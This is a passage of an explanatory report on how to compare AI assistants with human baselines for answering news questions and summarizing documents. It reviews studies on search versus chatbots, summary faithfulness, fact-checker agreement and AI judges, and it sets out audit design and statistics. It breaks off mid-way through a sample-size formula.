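Marking a page of search results is far cheaper than recruiting people, and some researchers have tried to get closer to a human baseline by simulating the reader. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) put 150 yes-or-no health questions to four search engines and used software to extract an answer from each result. Their "lazy" reader accepted the first answer it found, usually after one or two results. Their "diligent" reader collected three answers, which took about five results,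 and chose the majority answer. The lazy reader did at least as well as the diligent one.

The search engines' accuracy was 60% to 70% when the researchers counted pages that gave no answer as failures, and 80% to 90% when they left those pages out. The AI models, all now old, scored about 80%. The simulated readers did worse than the models, even though they skipped pages without an answer.

Unlike these simulated readers, real people type bad queries, misread pages and cling to what they already believe. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. In the first, 3,006 people each saw three articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random half to search online before deciding. Searching raised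 the chance that someone would call a false article true from about 30% to 36%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points.

In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched online, and judged it again. Among those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed their answer to false. A third experiment found a similar effect for articles published three to six months earlier, which left time for fact-checks to appear.

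The wording of a search greatly affected its results. In the fifth experiment, about 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches containing that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" before it returned none. *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (2025) reanalysed the data and concluded that how people search affects their trust in a false article more than whether they search at all. No single results page can therefore represent what readers would find, and an auditor who writes the queries is doing part of the reader's job, probably better than the reader would.

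Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. Whether searching helps therefore depends on the mix of stories. It would look harmful in a test of only false stories, like NPR's, and mostly helpful in a test that resembled the news people ordinarily read, which has far more true stories than false ones.

Smaller studies are less consistent. *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023) found that searching helped students recognize true headlines but not false ones. However, 96% of them had already judged the false ones correctly, so searching could hardly improve that result. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people's average credibility rating for misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched, though they had not found the videos very credible to begin with. Aslett and colleagues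 have much stronger evidence, but they gathered it before AI summaries became common.

### Chatbot users against search users

In a few experiments, researchers have given some people a chatbot and others a search engine, then tested what they learned. Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 British people to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 before and after researching some of those topics. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and the two groups changed by nearly the same amount. The chatbot group took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than the search group.

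Luettgau and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they present it as evidence that chatbots and search are equally good. They estimated the benefit of doing research at 0.26 on their scale and the chatbot's advantage over search at 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The top of that range is half the benefit of doing research, so the chatbot could still have a worthwhile advantage. The chatbots also had no web search, and the topics were years old.

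Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in two nationally representative American samples. People who used ChatGPT to research crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, but about as much as people who used Google. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat*, gave 194 people either a chatbot or a search engine to research a long-running debate, such as whether to ban bottled water. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they could list afterwards or in how well they reasoned, though in this study the chatbot users took longer. However, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also cite experiments by Melumad and Yun, with over 10,000 participants, in which people who used AI gained shallower knowledge.

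None of these studies gives a human error rate that can be compared with an audit of AI news answers. Aslett's participants judged articles they were given, Luettgau's rated prewritten statements, and Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's listed arguments that did not have to be true. There seems to be no published study in which ordinary people used a search engine to answer fresh news questions in their own words and judges marked their answers for factual errors. Giving ordinary people the EBU's 30 questions would provide much of the missing evidence, although some of the answers have changed since 2025.

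### Average people, experts and teams

"A human" can mean several levels of performance. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a baseline for artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and give them the same instructions and tools as the AI. The AI's score would be the percentage of these people it beats.

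Comparing an AI with the general adult population suits questions about the public. It would show, for example, that an assistant answers news questions better than 70% of adults would. It is a poor guide for a newsroom, because an assistant could beat 70% of adults and still be worse than every reporter there. Burnell and colleagues themselves say that such tests cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do.

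Ordinary people's scores can also be low because the answer key is doubtful. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests on topics such as irony and moral judgment. On average, they agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On one test, which asked whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most news questions have firmer answers than these, but the EBU's "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" might not. When most people in a baseline give the same "wrong" answer, an expert should recheck the answer key before anyone credits the AI with beating them.

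Trained experts set a higher standard, but how much higher depends on whether the auditor uses their average score, the best expert's score or the score of their joint answers. Suppose every journalist in a group has an 80% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and an assistant gets 85 out of 100 right.

| Bar | Expected score | Assistant's 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Average journalist | 80% | Above |
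| Highest scorer of 20 journalists | About 87% | Below |
| Majority vote of three | 90% | Below |
| Majority vote of five | 94% | Below |

The highest scorer in this example is luckier than the others but no more skilled. Testing more journalists would raise the top score further without anyone's skill changing, so the top score is a poor baseline. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to measure.

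The team's advantage is more real. Aslett and colleagues relied on it when they treated the most common verdict of six professional fact-checkers as the truth. But the calculation assumes that the journalists err independently. If all five read the same faulty agency report, voting would not help. A team is the right comparator when a team would otherwise do the work, as on an election desk, but the average is fairer when a reporter would check a date alone.

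### One death toll, three comparators

Suppose a ferry sinks off the invented island of Tarrow early one morning, and at 3 pm someone asks an AI assistant how many people have died. The coastguard reported 12 deaths at 9 am, and the top search results still show that number in their headlines. A national broadcaster's free page lists 19. The coastguard raised its count to 34 at 2:30 pm, but only the Tarrow Gazette has reported it, behind a paywall. The assistant finds the broadcaster's page and answers 19.

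| Comparator | Time and tools | Answer | How the assistant compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader | 5 minutes, search engine, free pages | 12 | Better |
| Journalist | 30 minutes, search engine, free pages | 19 | Level |
| Journalist | 30 minutes, search engine, Gazette subscription | 34 | Worse |
| Specialist | A week, phone calls, hospital records | 38 | No fair comparison |

The assistant's figure of 19 is out of date in every row, so the choice of comparator only affects whether a person would have done better. The two journalists are equally skilled and differ only in whether they have a subscription. If the audit measures how well an assistant researches, the assistant and the journalist should have the same access. If it measures what a newsroom would lose by relying on the assistant, the journalist should keep the subscription and also have a phone, since one call to the coastguard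 would have produced the figure of 34.

The specialist's figure of 38 includes four people who died in hospital that evening. It is the best figure for a history of the disaster, but it is the wrong answer to a question asked at 3 pm, and judging everyone against it would mark the Gazette's figure wrong too.

Timing can also distort the comparison when the news is changing. If the broadcaster updates its page to 34 at 3:20 pm, the journalist without a subscription will find the new figure before the half hour is up and appear to beat an assistant that answered at 3:00. Asking the assistant again at 3:30 would remove that advantage, but the user wanted the answer at 3:00.

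## Testing human and AI summaries side by side

Researchers have often asked people and AI models to summarize the same document, but the results conflict. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) found that GPT-4's summaries contained fewer errors than human ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that people beat five much newer models. AI models are unlikely to have got worse at summarizing since 2023, so differences between the tests probably explain the conflict.

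The tests differ partly in what they count as an error. A summary is faithful if it says only what its source text supports, and factual if what it says is true, whatever the source says. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage claiming that water has a smell. A summary that says "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful, while one that repeats the passage is faithful but false.

### How people lost in 2023

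Pu and colleagues collected 50 documents for each of five tasks, and annotators marked the errors in the human and GPT-4 summaries. Some errors contradicted the source. Others were extrinsic content, meaning material that is not in the source text, whether true or false. The published totals and percentages give this breakdown:

| Task | Human, contradicts source | Human, not in source | GPT-4, contradicts source | GPT-4, not in source |
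|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news story | 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Several news stories | 17 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| News story, summarized in another language | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Dialogue | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Computer code | 5 | 41 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 44 | 107 | 26 | 17 |

The human summaries had 151 errors and GPT-4's had 43. Extrinsic content, meaning information not in the source, accounts for 90 of the 108 extra human errors, and it counted as an error even if it was true. Without it, people still made more errors than GPT-4, 44 to 26, but most of that difference comes from summaries that each covered several news stories. Excluding extrinsic content also put people about level with GPT-4 on computer code, where they had seemed five times as error-prone.

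The human summaries were also an odd baseline. For the news tasks, Pu and colleagues followed the methods of older datasets, which reuse text that publishers have already printed with their articles. For the Chinese summaries, they ran English summaries through Google Translate and had a linguistics student correct the output, so some of the errors counted as human in that row may have come from Google Translate.

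### Why old reference summaries make a poor baseline

A reference summary is the human-written summary that a dataset supplies as its model answer. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, examined the references in two standard news datasets. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights printed with each article, and XSum uses the bold opening of BBC stories. Annotators rated 84% of the CNN/DailyMail references as faithful, but only 37% of the XSum ones. OpenAI's Instruct Davinci, one of the best models in the study, scored 99% and 97% on the same datasets.

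XSum removes the opening sentence from a BBC article and treats it as a summary of what remains. If a person's name or age appears only in the opening, the rest of the article can't support it, and a reporter introducing a story has no reason to repeat every fact further down. The 37% therefore does not mean that the BBC gets most of its opening sentences wrong.

These references also made the models that learned from them less faithful. When Zhang and colleagues showed Instruct Davinci five XSum examples before asking for a summary, its faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%, apparently because it was imitating people who hadn't been writing summaries.

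For a better baseline, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers to summarize 100 of the articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. The writers had experience with blog posts and product descriptions, passed a trial round, and earned $4 per article for an estimated 12 to 15 minutes' work. Annotators rated 93% of a sample of the writers' summaries as faithful, compared with 98% for Instruct Davinci. That gap could be due to chance. The model also had an advantage because half of its summaries in this comparison were supposed to be one sentence long, which leaves less room for error.

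In a separate blind comparison, six judges were evenly split between the freelancers' summaries and the model's, both of which averaged just over 50 words. The judges barely agreed with one another about which summaries were better, so the tie is weak evidence of what any individual reader would prefer.

Instruct Davinci also copied longer passages from the articles than the freelancers did, averaging about 12 words to their two. Copying helps a summary stay faithful, since a sentence lifted whole from an article can hardly misstate it. A newsroom that wants summaries in its own words should compare people and models on that task, because a model may lose some of its advantage when it has to paraphrase.

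### One sentence, two checks

Even with better human summaries, evaluators have to decide whether a true detail counts as an error when the source doesn't mention it. Suppose a council notice says only that the Mill Street bridge in the invented town of Ostrey closed on 3 March because of cracks. A writer summarizes it as "The Mill Street bridge, which opened in 1931, closed on 3 March." The notice doesn't give the opening year, but the town's website correctly gives it as 1931. The table also shows what would happen if the writer had put 1913 instead.

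| Claim | Checked against the notice alone | Checked against the notice and the web |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on 3 March | Correct | Correct |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | Error | Correct |
| The bridge opened in 1913 | Error | Error |

A checker who uses only the notice will mark one of the writer's two claims wrong whether the year is 1931 or 1913, so useful background and invention get the same score. Searching the web distinguishes them, but it may not catch a mistake in the notice itself. If the council had misprinted the closing date, a summary that repeated the misprint would probably pass both checks.

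Which check is fairer depends on the instructions. An editor who asked only for the contents of the notice has reason to object to the addition of 1931, but a resident who wants to know about the bridge does not.

The choice of baseline matters in current audits too. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of American news articles from the AI tools built into three web browsers. They used GPT-5.5 to check every sentence against the article alone. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out.

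Xia and colleagues report the 82.8% as the summaries' accuracy. If every unverifiable sentence were true, the figure would be over 97%. The true accuracy is somewhere in between, perhaps nearer the higher figure, because a close reading of 880 sentences found that complete inventions were rare. Most of the faults were loose wording or added background.

The same problem affects the ranking of the browsers. Edge scored 88% and Chrome 77%, but most of that gap comes from unverifiable sentences, which made up 10% of Edge's sentences and 20% of Chrome's. The articles contradicted 1.8% of Edge's sentences and 3.3% of Chrome's. Chrome may add more background. No people summarized the same articles, so it is unknown whether a journalist would beat 82.8%, and one who liked to add context might not.

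### How people won in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 between March and May 2026. The documents to be summarized came from five datasets: Chinese web novels, scientific papers to be explained to the public, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded conference talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test compared 1,820 sets of six summaries, one from a human and one from each model, without knowing which was which.

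The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, on a five-point scale, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence. This may help explain why human summaries do worse in studies that ask only for an overall preference, since a reader can judge how smoothly a summary reads without opening the source.

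The human summaries were again the datasets' own reference summaries, which the models might have seen in training. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset. The workers followed the instructions given to the models and could consult outside sources, but not AI tools. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets, by 0.03 to 0.09 points.

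Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' exposure to the old references had made the human lead look smaller than it was. That is possible, but the new writers had also read the instructions, unlike the original ones, and had up to two hours per summary. Zhang's freelancers, who spent about 15 minutes per article, had only tied with a far weaker model. The two groups summarized different material, so time may not explain the difference, but a newsroom whose staff have ten minutes for a summary shouldn't assume they would do as well as Liu's writers.

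The results are also a weak guide to news. Only 200 of the 1,820 sets that people judged came from ordinary journalism, and those used groups of news articles. None of the datasets involves summarizing a single news story, which is what a browser usually does. When AI judges scored the summaries of scientific papers, the human lead in faithfulness was 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 for the longest third. Most news stories are much shorter than a scientific paper, so people may have a smaller lead on them. Successors to the five models may also have narrowed the gap.

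### Did the fact-checking decide the result?

Liu and colleagues also ran a much larger fact check, using all 11,499 available documents. Four automatic methods split each summary into claims and looked for support in the source document and on the web. Human summaries scored higher on all four, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a 0-to-1 scale.

GPT-5.4 did the checking in all four methods, so they share its weaknesses and their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. It was also checking its own summaries, though any bias towards them should have hurt the human score. A more serious worry is that a web search could have found the human summaries, because those of the scientific papers are published news articles and the European Union publishes official summaries of its laws. A claim would then look well supported because the checker had found the text it came from.

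Fortunately, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with web search switched off. These are the average scores when only the source document counted as evidence:

| Dataset | Human | Average of five models | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| Scientific papers for the public | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| Groups of news articles | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
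| Conference talks | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| European Union laws | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

People kept their lead on four of the five datasets, so web search cannot explain the overall result. On the fifth, the scientific papers, all five models beat the human writers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to journalists adding true background that is missing from the paper, like the year in the bridge example. The human score recovered when the checkers could search the web again.

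Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies made people look worse than they are by checking summaries against the source alone. Their own test suggests that this explains only part of the conflict with the 2023 results. On groups of news articles, Pu and colleagues counted 62 human errors and five by GPT-4. Liu and colleagues also checked summaries of groups of news articles against the source alone, but people did better. Both studies used the same rule for additions, so something else must have reversed the result. The quality of the human summaries is the obvious explanation, but Pu and colleagues also used human annotators where Liu and colleagues used software, so nobody can be sure.

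Liu and colleagues also say that people more often add material on purpose, as context, while models more often make it up. That may be true on average, but models add sound background too. Among the difficult summaries that Bao and colleagues examined, 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had no flaw worse than a true or sensible addition. An auditor should therefore check what both the people and the models added before deciding which additions not to count as errors.

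Some errors fail both checks. Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write an abstract for their own paper, which none of the models could have seen. Every model made at least one mistake, for eight in total. Claude wrote that the paper used eight measures of language, but it used seven. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, when GPT-5.4 itself had. A reader would have no reason to doubt either claim without going back to the paper. However, this test covered only one paper, and Liu and colleagues knew it better than an ordinary checker would.

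### When a summary claims too much

A summary can also go wrong by making a finding sound broader than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three signs of this: dropping the limits on who was studied, restating a past result as a general truth in the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

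One trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two specific doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, a claim a doctor could act on. Other cases are much milder. Peters and Chin-Yee's examples of overgeneralizing include DeepSeek changing "was associated" to "is associated" in a summary of research on weight-loss surgery and cancer, a change many careful journalists would also make.

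Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors, and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek produce 600 summaries of them. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad generalizations. The odds of containing one were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts' summaries.

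The paper's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad generalization, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice as many. The ratio is also an average across models with very different results. The odds were about twice the experts' for one set of GPT-4 Turbo summaries and 29 times the experts' for DeepSeek's.

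All these models are now old, and the medical comparison left out Anthropic's Claude models, which had stayed close to the original when summarizing abstracts. The experts were also a demanding baseline. They were writing for other experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that a university press office may have stronger reasons to exaggerate. An AI model could therefore do worse than these experts and still do better than a press release.

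This kind of error is also a reason not to rely on web evidence alone. A checker who searched for "weight-loss surgery is associated with less cancer" could find pages that agree and pass the claim, even if the summarized study supported only a narrower one. The source-only check penalizes added background too heavily, but it catches overstatement that a web search might miss. For science news, an auditor should run both checks and report the results separately.

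### Trials at work

Workplace trials use more realistic tasks, but most measure overall quality, of which errors are only one part. ASIC, the Australian corporate regulator, tested Meta's Llama2-70B in one such trial. Language Log reports that the material was five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The model had to find every mention of ASIC, along with recommendations and page references. According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, assessors scored the human summaries at 81% and the AI summaries at 47%. One assessor called the AI version "wordy and pointless", which is a serious fault in a summary but not a factual error. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports ASIC's view that future models will probably do better.

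Eisenstadt (2025), in *Can ChatGPT help science writers*, reports that the press office of the journal *Science* began testing ChatGPT Plus in December 2023 to see whether it could describe new research in the office's own style. The chatbot did not meet the team's standards. According to The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025), the team thought it could transcribe research but not translate it. This result is useful to an editor, but a failure to match a house style doesn't give an error rate.

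The most useful newsroom trial is in CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025). The journalist Hilke Schellmann and a team of academics, journalists and research assistants had ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize local government meetings from three places in the US. They ran each request five times and compared the results with summaries the team had written.

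For summaries of about 200 words, every tool except Gemini beat the human versions, with more facts and almost no invented ones. At about 500 words, the AI summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions. Each human summary took three to four hours to write, while each AI summary took about a minute.

The long summaries mainly failed by leaving things out. ChatGPT-4o got fewer than 1% of its facts wrong, so a comparison based only on false claims would have missed its main weakness. An editor deciding whether to send a reporter to a council meeting needs to know about both false claims and omissions.

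However, the figure of one half comes from a comparison that used the human summaries as the standard, so they could not score worse than the AI ones. CJR reports how many of the facts in the human summaries also appeared in the AI ones, but not the reverse. If the AI summaries included important decisions that the team had left out, this measure would not count those decisions. In a fairer test, someone who had written none of the summaries would list the important facts from each meeting and score both sets of summaries against that list.

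## Designing and running the comparison

A comparison can go wrong before anyone marks an answer. This section uses the example of a study that compares an AI assistant with journalists who answer the same news questions using the web within a fixed time. A study with a different human baseline would need different people but much the same steps.

### Choosing the questions

Researchers should use questions that people really ask and draw them at random from a long list. If they choose by hand, they will probably favour interesting questions, which are often hard. The assistants the EBU tested failed several times as often on questions about Trump's trade policy as on questions about the World Cup, so the choice of a few questions can decide the result.

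Public requests to chatbots are one source of real questions. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) sampled 47,899 requests from users of X who asked its chatbot, Grok, whether a post was true. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Wack and Warren calculate that 39 professional fact-checking organizations rated only 8% of the claims they checked as true. An auditor who took questions from fact-checkers' websites would therefore learn mostly whether journalists and assistants can spot false claims, and very little about whether they reject true ones.

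Hard questions are still useful if the auditor reports them separately. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested AI answers about politics with 3,135 prompts. Of these, 1,500 came from places such as Reddit and kept their original wording. Experts wrote another 750, partly to expose rare failures, and the remaining 885 were synthetic and filled gaps in coverage. An error rate for all 3,135 prompts therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the experts wrote.

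The questions should also stay secret until the test. Burnell and colleagues recommend this for AI tests in general, because a test is a poor measure of a system's ability if the system has already seen the answers.

### Fixing the date, the sources and the length

The journalists and the assistant should start on each question at the same moment, and judges should mark the answers against what was known then. Wilde and colleagues gave their fact-checkers the date of every answer so they could do this. The researchers should also save a copy of every page either side opened, since news pages change.

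The journalists and the assistant should get the same instructions, word for word, and the same access to sources. Small differences in format can have large effects. People's accuracy on the same picture questions fell by 16 to 21 points when Kang and colleagues offered the original two to five answer options instead of only two.

AI models can write answers of different lengths even when given the same instructions. Wilde and colleagues told four models to answer accurately and concisely, and the average answer ranged from 11 factual claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 19 for Grok 4.3. Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, so a word limit, such as 120 to 150 words, makes the comparison fairer.

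### Getting people to try

Journalists who are paid too little for the time a question takes will hurry, and their extra mistakes will make the AI look better. Suppose they get 15% of answers wrong when they spend 20 minutes on each, and 25% when they spend five. An assistant that gets 20% wrong is less accurate than the careful journalists but more accurate than the hurried ones.

A flat fee per answer rewards hurrying, so paying for time with a bonus for accuracy is better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example of good practice in which 15 experts earn $200 an hour, plus bonuses for scores above 60%, 70% and 80%. Afterwards, 14 of them rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. Few news studies have the budget for this, but all of them can report what they paid and how long people took.

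Simple checks can catch people who aren't trying. Kang and colleagues put eight attention checks in their online test and excluded anyone who failed more than two. A news study could include a few questions that any journalist would get right after one search.

The researchers should also record which tools the human participants had. On the V\* test, which asks about small details in large pictures, the published human score is 99%. Kang and colleagues gave people unlimited time on a sample of the same items and measured a score of 61%. They suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. A journalist without a newspaper subscription is similarly limited, and readers of the study need to know that.

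### Hiding who wrote what

Judges who know which answers come from an AI may check them more closely. Suppose 20% of the answers on each side contain an error, and judges catch 70% of the errors in the journalists' answers but 90% in the assistant's. The study will report an error rate of 14% for the journalists and 18% for the assistant, a difference due entirely to the judging.

Even with the names removed, bullet points, bold type or a closing offer of further help may show that an AI wrote an answer, so someone who isn't judging should put every answer into one plain format. Judges may still be able to tell from the prose. Liu and colleagues found that people's summaries had a more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences than AI summaries, which also kept closer to the order of the source.

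Judges can check for factual errors without seeing the prose if an editor splits each answer into a list of single claims. Wilde and colleagues kept a claim only if it made sense alone, was specific enough to check, contained one assertion and preserved the meaning of the original. A second person needs to check that the meaning is preserved, because a careless editor can introduce an error that the writer never made. Judges still need the full text to mark omissions and misleading emphasis.

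To check whether the disguise worked, the researchers can ask a separate group of readers to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each answer. If the readers are right about half the time, the disguise is good. The judges are a poor choice for this test because they may guess "AI" whenever they have found an error.

The judges should receive the human and AI answers mixed in random order. If they mark all the journalists' answers in the first week and all the assistant's in the second, any change in their strictness will look like a difference between people and AI. Having the same pair of judges mark every answer to a question also helps, because a harsh judge will then mark both the human and AI answers harshly.

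### How often do fact-checkers agree?

Two people should rate each answer independently, since one person's ratings don't show how much the result depends on that person. Even professionals often disagree. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*, an article on the vaccine alliance's website, reports that fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time, while an early 2025 version of Grok agreed with them about 55% of the time. It attributes both figures to "one preliminary study" that it doesn't name.

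The figures match those in *@Grok Is This True?*, a February 2026 working paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand. On a sample of 100 posts from X, fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time and with Grok 54.5% of the time. According to Wack and Warren, the revised September version covers 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers, who agreed with one another 59.3% of the time and with Grok 57.9% of the time. Grok's shortfall has therefore shrunk from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4.

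Fact-checkers can disagree without flatly contradicting each other, so the 64% and 59% figures don't imply flat contradiction on four posts in ten. Renault and colleagues also compared Grok with Perplexity. The two chatbots' verdicts differed on 47.4% of posts, but were opposite ("true" and "false") on only 13.6%. The other disagreements were milder. If people disagree in the same way, most of their disputes are about how true a partly true post is.

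Agreement also depends on who chose the claims. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 claims that both had checked, and found one conflict after adjusting for minor differences in their rating scales. But both organizations choose what to check, and they may well avoid claims that nobody can settle. They also rate most claims false, which makes agreement easier. PolitiFact rates 11% of its claims true or mostly true, and Snopes 29%. If they assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still agree about 66% of the time.

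Researchers therefore often use measures of agreement that correct for chance. On Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Experts who checked AI claims for Wilde and colleagues reached an alpha of only 0.39 on whether a claim was true. They agreed more, at 0.72, on whether an answer was politically neutral, which most people would expect to be the harder question. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly see a serious problem with the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires.

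Better instructions can help judges agree. When experts classified the sources that AI answers cited, their agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after Wilde and colleagues refined the guidelines. Researchers running a news study should do a pilot, look at what the judges disagreed about, and rewrite the marking guide before the real test. The guide should say whether a claim about "most" of something needs a count.

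### What disagreement does to the gap

Suppose two judges each object to 20% of the answers and agree on 80% of them, which is roughly what an alpha of 0.39 means when a fifth of the material is wrong. Both judges then object to 10% of the answers, and at least one objects to 30%. The error rate is therefore 30% if one objection is enough to count an answer as wrong, and 10% if both judges must object.

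A third, senior judge can settle the disputed 20%, as in Wilde and colleagues' study, but must also not know who wrote the answers. If the senior judge upholds the objection in 60% of disputes about the assistant and 40% of disputes about the journalists, that alone creates a gap of four points. With this much disagreement, a gap of three or four points is weak evidence of a real difference unless it appears under all three ways of counting errors: one objection, two objections, and the senior judge's decision.

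Random mistakes by judges make real gaps look smaller. Suppose 10% of the journalists' answers and 20% of the assistant's contain an error, and careless judges catch 60% of the flawed answers but wrongly object to 20% of the sound ones. They will report error rates of 24% for the journalists and 28% for the assistant, a gap of four points instead of ten. Careless marking therefore makes it easier for an AI to appear as good as people. Collecting more answers does not correct this, and it makes the wrong result look more certain.

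### Can an AI do the judging?

An AI judge is inexpensive and does not tire, and Wilde and colleagues used one to check the claims in about 12,500 answers. Its F1 score against their experts' final verdicts was 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. It tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted, but senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 of those rejections and found that 60% were correct or based on a reasonable objection. The experts had evidently missed some real errors, such as an answer's claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some remained.

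False alarms add up in long answers. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, about 29% of fully accurate answers with 17 claims will seem to contain an error.

AI judges may also favour their own writing. Liu and colleagues, who cite earlier evidence of this bias, had five AI models rate summaries written by people and by the same five models. They excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries and averaged the other four models' ratings. When they included the self-ratings, some of the rankings of people against models reversed.

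Wilde and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because their fact-checking judge used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was also the most accurate model they tested. It made a false claim in 8.9% of its answers, compared with 24.6% for the next best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 may be that much more accurate, but it may also make the same error when writing a claim and when checking it. Repeating the check with another company's model would show how much this affects the results.

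Excluding a model's votes on its own work may not prevent bias when its answers are compared with a human's. Liu and colleagues found that different AI models write in similar ways, so all of them might prefer AI prose to a journalist's. That didn't seem to happen in their study, where the AI judges preferred the human summaries slightly more often than people did, but it could still happen with news answers. Researchers should compare the AI judge with human judges on a few hundred answers, and report its false alarms separately for the journalists' answers and the assistant's. Wilde and colleagues checked their judge only on AI answers, so nobody knows how it would rate a reporter's answers.

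AI judges seem to do better when someone gives them the evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test on claims PolitiFact had already checked, and warns that performance could be worse on breaking news. For now, it is sensible to have an AI find evidence and flag suspicious claims in both sides' answers, and have people decide which are wrong.

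### How many answers are enough?

Many studies report that two groups "did not differ significantly" and leave readers to conclude that they are equal. A small study will nearly always find no significant difference, because it can't detect one. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the AI is not much worse. Researchers set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall against the comparator that they would still count as parity. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the gap, which is the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. The AI passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

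With a margin of five points, some possible results are:

| Answers per side | Journalists wrong | Assistant wrong | Interval for the gap, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 21% | −2.5 to 4.5 | Parity |
| 1,000 | 20% | 23% | −0.6 to 6.6 | Undecided |
| 100 | 20% | 21% | −10.2 to 12.2 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 20% | 30% | 6.2 to 13.8 | Assistant worse |

In the second row the difference is not significant, yet the assistant could easily be six points worse.

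The number of answers each side needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

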